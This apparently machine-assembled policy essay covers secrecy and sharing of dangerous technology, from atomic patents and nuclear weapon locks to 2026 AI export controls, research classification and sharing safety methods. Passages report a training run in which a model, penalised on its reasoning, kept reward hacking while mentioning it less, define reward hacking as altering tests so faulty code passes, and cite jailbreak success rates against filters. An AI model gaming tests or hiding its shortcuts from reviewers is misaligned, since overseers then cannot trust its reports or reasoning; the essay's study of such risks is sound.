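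*Incentives & Awards*, part of a mid-1970s patent study by the federal energy agency, describes what followed. A special board heard the inventors' claims and had received 38 by the time of the study. Nobody had an obvious way to set the price. When officials asked Fermi what royalty he wanted on the basic reactor patent, he suggested "a penny a neutron". The board took a median of three years and four months to close a case, and one case lasted 18 years. Four claims that concerned reactors and enriched uranium worth billions of dollars, including one on a basic enrichment process, settled for less than $1 million in total. At a hearing in 1964, Congressman Craig Hosmer accused the board of wearing inventors down until they accepted meagre sums, which the commission's lawyer denied.

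Civilian patents remained legal, but secrecy created a risk of monopoly. Taxpayers had paid for nearly all the classified research, yet only a few contractors could see it, so those firms could patent the next steps before anyone else knew enough to compete. Congress therefore gave the commission the power to license private patents to others.

U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* sets out two routes to a compulsory licence. The commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if both the invention and its licensing were of primary importance to the atomic programme, and then license other firms to use it. A firm could also apply for a licence itself, and the commission had to hold a hearing within 60 days. The firm had to show that the invention was of primary importance to atomic energy, that its own work needed the licence and served the Act's aims, and that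 the owner would not license it on reasonable terms.

A commission official gave Congress an example in 1959. Suppose a company builds a reactor to supply a town with electricity, and somebody later gets a patent covering its fuel elements. Normally the patent owner could ask a court to shut the reactor down. Under the Act, the company could get a licence and keep the reactor running, and the patent owner would receive a reasonable royalty.

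The commission told Congress in 1959 that it had never used the power and that nobody had applied for a licence. In 1964 it reported that it still had not used the power. By the mid-1970s the Picker Corporation and Hewlett-Packard had applied for licences. President Eisenhower had hoped the industry would outgrow the provision in about five years, but Congress renewed it four times. The provision covers only patents that inventors applied for before September 1979, and almost all of those expired long ago.

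The commission seldom needed to compel patent owners to license their inventions because it already owned so many patents itself. Inventions made under its contracts normally belonged to it, and by 1964 it held about 3,300 patents, which it licensed free to American industry. It had issued more than a thousand licences, most of them to small firms. Officials also argued that having the power to compel licences was enough to keep patent owners reasonable, while industry representatives complained that it discouraged private research.

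In 1959 James Ramey, then on the staff of the congressional committee, asked whether other firms would hold back from using a reactor safety device while the patent of the company that developed it was pending. The commission's lawyer thought they would not, because anyone who knew about the device could use it until the patent issued, and companies commonly negotiated royalties in advance. But the lawyer was assuming that the other firms knew how the device worked.

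The atomic licence didn't cover know-how. At the 1964 hearing, officials said a contractor could keep the know-how it brought to a government project, but knowledge it gained at public expense should go to everyone. They admitted that the two were hard to separate in a finished product. In 1970, the Senate's version of the Clean Air Act's compulsory licence covered trade secrets and know-how, including manuals, blueprints and drawings, and allowed terms that barred recipients from passing them on. The final law left out trade secrets and know-how.

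### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the correct code. In 1960 members of Congress visiting Europe found American bombs on allied aircraft with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons there. A lock doesn't make a weapon more powerful, so it seems easy to share.

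The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, publicly described the idea without revealing the engineering. The Soviet Union later built its own locks, although it had strong reasons to keep control of its weapons anyway.

American help to France was more discreet. In the 1970s, American scientists reportedly listened to French plans for their weapons and indicated which ideas were mistaken, without having to describe an American design. Access to a safety method does not guarantee its adoption. Britain had legal access to American weapons information under a 1958 agreement, but for decades its own weapons lacked safety locks. The Royal Navy preferred to trust its officers.

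The Clinton administration refused to share the locks with China in the early 1990s. The United States later refused Pakistan as well, according to a *New York Times* account reproduced in *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007). Officials debated sharing the locks with Pakistan after its nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of September 2001. Many government experts favoured sharing because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Others feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks, and the State Department and other agencies held that a transfer would be illegal. As the NZ Herald also reported, the Bush administration chose other kinds of assistance, including training and equipment for guarding the weapons from outside.

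In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia to explain this uneven record. He attributes it largely to how complicated the technology was. The first locks were simple enough that a competent weapons laboratory could build one after hearing the general idea. Later locks were part of the weapon's internal design, so that a thief could not simply remove them. To help another country build one, American experts would have had to discuss how weapons work and pass on practical knowledge in person, which required both sides to trust each other.

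Russian and American weapons scientists built such trust through years of visits to each other's laboratories in the 1990s, and their governments agreed in 1994 to exchange information on warhead safety and security. Contacts with Chinese laboratories began in the same decade but collapsed after American accusations of nuclear espionage in 1999. The United States had few such ties with Pakistan.

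The official account in Lewis gives the law more weight than Ding does. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is one of those other states because it tested too late. But the treaty recognises China as a nuclear power, so that ban cannot explain the refusal to help China. American law also restricts the transfer of Restricted Data, but governments found ways to help France and Russia when they wanted to. Legal limits probably made refusal easier without always being the reason for it.

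Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that could disable their weapons. To check, they would have had to learn exactly how the lock worked, which American officials did not want to reveal. Fitting the lock would also have required Pakistan to disclose something about its own warheads. Publishing the basic principles avoids both problems because the recipient can design its own lock, though it may design a poor one. Lewis recalls a colleague's 1999 article urging the United States to declassify those principles after Pakistan's military coup.

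Another objection is that locks could make weapons more dangerous in a crisis. A government that fears theft or mutiny may store its warheads in pieces, far from the missiles, as Pakistan was widely believed to do. With reliable locks, it might feel safe enough to assemble the weapons and send them to the front, where commanders could use them within minutes. Unauthorised use would become less likely, but hasty authorised use would become more likely. The objection is weaker for a country that already keeps its weapons ready, as the Soviet Union did, because locks would reduce the risk of unauthorised use there without adding much to the risk of hasty use. Whether to share locks therefore depends on how the recipient keeps its weapons now and how locks would change that.

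RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the example of the locks to suggest that exchanging risk-management procedures or incident reports with China may be safer than technical cooperation on AI. Meanwhile, the channels that made nuclear cooperation possible have narrowed. NTI (2026), a nuclear security nonprofit, reports that rivalry has derailed official contacts between the United States and China on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still meet unofficially, most recently in July 2026 at a centre outside Beijing that their governments jointly opened ten years earlier.

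## Keeping AI capability advances secret

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for all users that day. The government had never before used export law against an AI model in this way. The order restricted access to the models but did not stop Anthropic from telling people how it had trained them. Some researchers have proposed controlling that knowledge too, by classifying AI research like nuclear research or by banning some of it under a treaty.

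### The June 2026 order

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying abilities. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected users, and on 9 June released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. Three days later, after someone reported a way to bypass safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the order. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

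The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This one covered every foreign national in the world, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Lutnick relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence and on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used the power to impose interim controls.

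Anthropic shut out all users because it could not block only foreign ones at such short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

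Four House members from both parties also questioned the order (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked Lutnick whether other models, including some that anyone can download, had the same abilities, and whether the department had given the public notice that the 2018 law requires.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

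No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The government had similarly avoided rulings on secrecy orders and on the hydrogen bomb article by withdrawing before judges could decide.

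The main legal question is whether a company exports a model by letting a foreigner use it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because a user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights, design or source code. Between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department issued three opinions that treated remote use of software as outside export law. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that the present law does not.

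The order worked quickly because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, but nobody can switch off a training method that engineers already know. A ban on telling foreign nationals about methods would also disrupt laboratories that employ foreign nationals, some of whom may have invented the methods.

### Pausing research on encryption

In the second half of 2026 the government also tried to limit what developers discovered. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three paused, but *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reports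 that they have.

The NSA is considering formal rules that could require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see findings first. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that officials may also limit commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Such rules would go well beyond the NSA's 1980s arrangement with cryptographers, which left researchers free to refuse.

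*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limits on finding weaknesses in encryption could leave the public, businesses and the government itself more exposed. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that major companies and independent experts also expect such controls to harm national security. These critics have a good case, because a bank that does not know its encryption is weak has little reason to replace it. But the NSA has also publicly urged organisations to upgrade, which they can do without learning how an attack works. Users of the Data Encryption Standard similarly benefited from a defence that the standard's designers did not explain.

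Proposals to restrict AI research mostly concern methods of building more powerful AI, rather than things an AI system discovers, such as a weakness in encryption.

### Classification modelled on nuclear law

Mark and Scher examine a scheme in which Congress would let certain agencies classify AI research, even if a private company funded it. Researchers could publish their findings only after the government declassified them. A separate licensing system would control the release of finished models. If chips are like nuclear fuel, they write, then "algorithmic advances are the nuclear science". They offer the scheme as an example of what the law might allow, and do not argue that it should come before other policies.

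The government would need a new law, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect Congress to authorise an agency clearly before it takes on a power of great economic or political importance. Agencies also make rules slowly, and Mark and Scher worry that rulemaking could not keep up with AI. If officials took a year to classify a technique that gave its owner a six-month lead, the order would come too late to protect that lead.

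Congress could avoid the delay by making a category of AI research secret from the start, as it did with Restricted Data. But nuclear weapons research involved a small number of laboratories, most of them working for the government. A category that covered every way to make a model cheaper or more capable would include much of the daily work of a commercial AI laboratory. The laboratory's engineers would need clearances to do their jobs, and university researchers might break the law by publishing an ordinary paper.

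Even a well-drafted law would not protect the secrets from spies or careless employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which an AI technique could leak and describe five levels of protection against increasingly capable adversaries.

| Level of protection | Typical measures | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and the best ordinary industry practice | Small |
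| 3 | Formal rules for sensitive data, programmes against disloyal insiders, separated networks, checks on suppliers | Substantial, but probably manageable for an ordinary company |
| 4 and 5 | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on travel and communication | Likely to change how the whole organisation works |

At the higher levels, the main principle is compartmentalisation, which means each employee learns only what the job requires. The same rule slowed the Manhattan Project and kept safety information from workers at Oak Ridge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect strict secrecy about techniques to reduce productivity more than strict protection of model weights. A company can restrict the weights to a few servers, but its researchers need to discuss their ideas. A government that wants its own country's developers to stay ahead would want to avoid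 that loss of productivity, while one that wants to slow everyone down might welcome it.

### A treaty that would stop some research

Secrecy lets whoever holds a technique keep using and improving it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would instead stop researchers from looking for certain techniques. The treaty aims to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than people before it is safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits research on better methods and the computing power used in training.

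The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Scher and colleagues say these limits would not last without research restrictions, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed. At the historical rate of about threefold a year, after a little over four years a run of 10²² operations could produce a model as capable as one that had needed 10²⁴. Developers could then build, without approval, the models the treaty was meant to prevent. A single large discovery could shorten that time. By one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at that rate.

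The draft divides "restricted research" into controlled research, which people may do under monitoring, and banned research. The restrictions cover work that contributes to frontier AI or that would make the treaty harder to enforce. Methods for training AI across many scattered computers might make enforcement harder, because inspectors could no longer look for a few large data centres. The treaty would still allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

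*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments might check that others were obeying restrictions on AI research. Many have precedents. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Whistleblowers could receive large rewards, just as people who report securities fraud in the United States can collect 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. AI systems could read a company's code and report only apparent violations, so foreign inspectors would not see its trade secrets.

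Small experiments would be much harder to catch. Scher cites a study in which a colleague, Peter Barnett, examined the innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty would allow clusters of up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities, so researchers could have done much of this work unobserved without exceeding that limit.

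However, a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked, because many methods that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. Inspectors could look for those chips. The project would also need people with rare skills. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and guesses that a criminal ban would reduce the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative. It also assumes that people do the research, but AI systems, which can be copied, now do a growing share of it.

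### Free-speech objections

An American law that stopped researchers from publishing would be a prior restraint on speech, which courts presume is unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research fully, and commercial research perhaps somewhat less.

That test suits some AI techniques much better than others. If a researcher published a cheap way to remove the safeguards from a model that people have already downloaded, someone could use the method to cause harm within days, and the researcher could not withdraw it. By contrast, a recipe that halves the cost of training could cause harm only after a reader trained a model and someone misused it or lost control of it. A judge might accept that this harm would be irreparable but not that it would be immediate.

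Supporters of classification can reply that the test was not designed for a danger that builds up through many small discoveries, none disastrous alone. They can also point to the temporary ban on *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article, though that decision does not bind other judges.

Other kinds of restriction might be easier to defend. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing system for releasing models, as long as companies could challenge decisions through a fair procedure. They expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms but not model weights. The government could also rely on consent. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review before publication. If the NSA requires clearances for work on sensitive cryptography, it may be able to obtain similar promises, though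 researchers could argue that a promise they must make to do private research is not voluntary.

Limits on experiments might also hold up better in court than limits on publication, because running a large computation looks more like conduct than speech. As AI systems take over more of the research, governments could monitor the systems instead of the people, and Scher expects this to raise fewer objections. A treaty would not remove the constitutional problem, since American courts put the Constitution above treaties.

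### How long a secret might last

Leading developers can make similar discoveries without sharing their work. VandeHei reports that on 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The government could have kept those weaknesses secret only by reaching an agreement with both companies and with anyone else who was close to finding them.

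Training methods are probably harder to rediscover than mathematical results. Researchers who attack an encryption system know what they are trying to break, and can often check quickly whether an attack works. A developer looking for a better training method doesn't know in advance what it is or whether it exists, and testing each candidate can take a long, expensive experiment.

But a rival laboratory can see when a competitor's model suddenly improves and infer that there is something to find. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Perfect secrecy about every American method could therefore have gained the United States roughly six months at most at the time, unless Chinese companies had been relying on American ideas to keep pace.

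Laboratories may also rediscover secret methods sooner as AI improves, because they could try many more ideas at once. Governments writing a secrecy rule for the methods of 2026 should therefore not assume that later methods will stay secret for as long.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can benefit from a secret method without discovering it, through distillation. The competitor sends many questions to a model trained with the method, then trains its own model on the answers. If a laboratory has found an expensive way to teach a model to solve hard programming problems, a rival could collect a million of that model's solutions and train a cheaper model to imitate them. The rival would learn little about the method but would gain some of the ability it produced.

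Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek distill its models, as Harvard Law Review notes. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A Harvard Law Review article expects the Commerce Department to defend the June order by arguing that distillation makes access to a model amount to access to its technology. The article finds this unconvincing because the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it.

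Distillation makes secrecy about methods much less useful if a developer sells access to the resulting model to everyone. To limit distillation, developers can check who their customers are, block accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, and hide the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Each measure also affects honest users. Hiding the reasoning, for example, hinders outside researchers who study it for signs that a model is deceiving people.

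### The loss of outside scrutiny

Secrecy can make AI more dangerous if it stops outsiders from noticing a developer's mistakes. Suppose a company finds a training method that makes its models much more capable but also more likely to deceive people. If the method is secret, outside researchers cannot test whether it makes other models more deceptive too, or work out how to correct that effect.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that scrutiny does not require publication. A developer could show its evidence in confidence to an independent evaluator, which would publish only its conclusions. Competitors would then learn little that could help them build more powerful models.

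Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Other specialists could not check whether it had misread the data, and policymakers could not see how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion that might justify new laws. The evaluator would also depend on the developer for access, which could discourage it from publishing bad news. Sharing the confidential evidence with several outside teams would reduce these problems without giving the evidence to competitors, although each additional team would make a leak more likely.

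Some people who fear superintelligent AI would go much further towards openness. *Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for joint American and Chinese regulation, would let anyone see nearly everything that an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments (discussed in Cotra 2026, *Total research transparency would be nice*). Governments would then discuss whatever alarmed them and perhaps agree to ban it.

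*Plan A* and the draft treaty both rely on an agreement between the United States and China, but they treat dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. Openness makes violations and mistakes easier to spot. It also gives everyone the methods needed to break the agreement, so it is safe only if governments can control the chips. Without an agreement, publishing everything would mainly help competitors catch up.

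Governments, too, can use secrecy to escape scrutiny. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models after NSA reviews that the public knew little about. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the federal framework for reviewing frontier models was unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If officials can also classify the research behind a model, Congress would need its own technical staff with security clearances to judge whether officials are hiding a dangerous method or an embarrassing decision.

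## Making AI developers share safety methods

No law in the United States or the European Union requires AI developers to share safety methods with competitors. Developers publish some methods anyway, and in September 2026 OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. A duty to share would matter most for the methods that companies hold back. But it might not make AI safer, because a developer with better safeguards may feel able to build a more dangerous system.

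### What developers share and withhold

In October 2026 Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes one of the company's training mistakes. In one training run, Google had accidentally let a penalty for reward hacking affect the model's written reasoning, which developers read for signs of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. The paper also explains why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

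Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a model was penalised based on its written reasoning and came to mention its shortcuts, or hacks, less often. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from about 11.2 per cent at the start of training to about 36.4 per cent at the end, and someone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed these. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. The run did not produce a model that Google sells, but any developer can apply the lesson by hiding the reasoning from whatever assigns the score.

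A filter is harder to share. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic wrote rules about dangerous topics, had a model generate examples from them, and trained filters on the examples. In Anthropic's automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but answering questions took about 24 per cent more computing power. Anthropic published the method but not the trained filters. A smaller company would have to make its own examples, learn which ones worked and pay for the extra computing, so it might not build the filter even after reading the paper.

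Voluntary disclosure also depends on companies keeping their word. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits, despite promises to governments to publish such information.

Companies share even less about attacks on their models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange some safety information. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is any start-up. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to recognise distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Members could usefully compare suspicious accounts, the networks those accounts use and patterns in their questions,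 because a customer blocked by one company can move to another.

The cooperation that OpenAI disclosed in September may go further. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared the cooperation to airlines helping one another with safety. The article doesn't name any specific method that the three companies exchanged.

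### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk". Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

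| Source of the duty | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | Does it include methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, published documents | A safety policy, and a summary of the risk assessment for each new frontier model | The public | In outline; the developer may remove trade secrets |
| SB 53, reports to the state | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
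| EU AI Act | Technical documents, including training methods and main design choices | The EU's AI Office, on request | Yes, in confidence |
| EU code of practice | A safety framework, and a report on each model's risks and safeguards | The AI Office; summaries go to the public where necessary | Partly, in confidence |

European officials can therefore learn a lot about how a safeguard works, while Californians mostly learn what a company has promised to do and what went wrong. Neither law gives rivals the details. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, so the AI Office could not simply send one company's filter design to another. It could warn the whole industry about a common weakness if the warning revealed no trade secrets.

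Congress has done less. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a bill on transparency, incident reports and outside audits had yet to reach the House floor. Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills the same month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 29 September, AI executives instead signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

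Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger law in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that other companies can adopt safety innovations "once published", and that responsible practices also spread through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. If so, the inventor of a safety method can benefit from it even after rivals copy it, provided people know who invented it.

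*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists five principles from Amodei's essay, none of which would require companies to share safety methods with competitors. Companies would assess risks, report serious incidents, and give sensitive information to independent evaluators, regulators or both. Evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei wants strong security for "algorithmic secrets", mainly to keep them from China. Evaluators who worked at several companies would soon notice if one had a much better safeguard than the others, but they could not share it unless their contracts or the law allowed them to.

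### Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

Amodei and OpenAI disagree about whether antitrust law hinders cooperation. In September, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and asked the government for a narrow waiver. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for one. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company did not need to wait for an exemption.

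The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law:

- **Exchanging information or assistance** about a listed AI risk. The risks include theft by China or another named adversary, help with biological or other weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over an AI system.
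- **Agreeing to delay or limit AI development or release** to reduce one of those risks. The companies would first have to tell the Justice Department in writing what the risk was and how far the restriction would go.

"Assistance" includes lending staff, which matters because engineers have much of the know-how. Suppose Anthropic sent two engineers to help OpenAI repair a virus filter. OpenAI would need internal controls to limit the use of the engineers' advice for anything else. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. Even then, a court could stop them at the attorney general's request if the attorney general showed that their cooperation was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

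The bill would allow sharing but not require it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the separate Senate bill after its introduction on 23 July.

Companies that cooperate might fear consumer lawsuits. On 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published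 them. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

Sharing safety methods is easier to defend than the alleged slowdown. If two companies share a filter, both sets of customers get a safer product, whereas an agreement to slow down withholds a better product from everyone. A single agreement can include both, as when the carmakers combined free patent licences with a promise not to release a device alone. The Banks–Schiff bill would exempt both, but Congress could exempt only the sharing of methods and leave agreements to slow down for a separate law.

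*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for an exemption. Researchers who find a dangerous flaw may need to call another company that day, but an advisory opinion from the antitrust agencies often takes months. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. New guidelines would help, but they would not bind private plaintiffs or states. In computer security, the agencies issued reassuring guidance in 2014, but Congress still had to pass an exemption in 2015. Its writers had proposed similar legislation through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors on this bill and supports it.

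Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. Senator Josh Hawley has ruled out any exemption for such powerful companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse".

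Good antitrust guidance would probably be enough for most exchanges of safety methods, particularly if an official attended and kept a record. It would help less with agreements to slow AI development. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected the public from unsafe work. A federal law that compelled a specific exchange would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obeyed it would have a strong defence.

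### When the government must pay for a secret

A duty to share would reduce the value of a developer's trade secrets, so the developer could demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* is unusually relevant because it concerned sharing safety research between competitors.

Pesticide makers must give the federal government test data on health and environmental effects before they can sell a product. Monsanto said its data had cost more than $23.6 million. A 1978 law let officials use one company's data when considering a rival's application. The first company had exclusive use of its data on certain new ingredients for ten years. For data outside that protection, a rival generally had to offer payment during the first 15 years after submission, and an arbitrator set the amount if the companies could not agree.

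The Supreme Court allowed Monsanto's claim only for trade secrets it submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. The company accepted the new terms by applying after the law changed.

Congress could use the same approach for AI by requiring developers to share future safety methods as a condition of selling frontier models, with an arbitrator to set the price. But an AI developer would have to receive the method itself and make it work. A pesticide maker's rival did not need to understand the data, because officials used it to judge the rival's product.

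Advance notice may not always protect the government. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could publish to protect public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled that this would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make raisin growers surrender part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about a licence to sell dangerous chemicals. A sharing law would therefore be more likely to survive a takings challenge if Congress first established a licensing system for frontier AI models, based on evidence that they are dangerous.

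The government would also owe less if it shared the method confidentially with a few developers, for safety use only, instead of publishing it.

### Could sharing increase the risk?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a well-known model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI would be safe. Taking more care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a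 rival's safe success somewhere in between.

Suppose one of two teams is ahead by 0.2, and each values the other's safe success at 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to it and losing only 0.25 (half of 0.5), so it would cut its safety to win. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, winning and losing would both be worth 0.2 to the second team, and it would have no reason to cut its safety further. The leader can therefore choose a safety level no higher than 0.4, a 40 per cent chance of a safe AI, without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

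The same calculation can include a method that halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, and the result depends on which teams have the method.

| Who has the method | Highest chance of a safe AI that the leader can afford |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% |
| Only the second team | 27% |
| Only the leader | 100% |
| Both teams | 80% |

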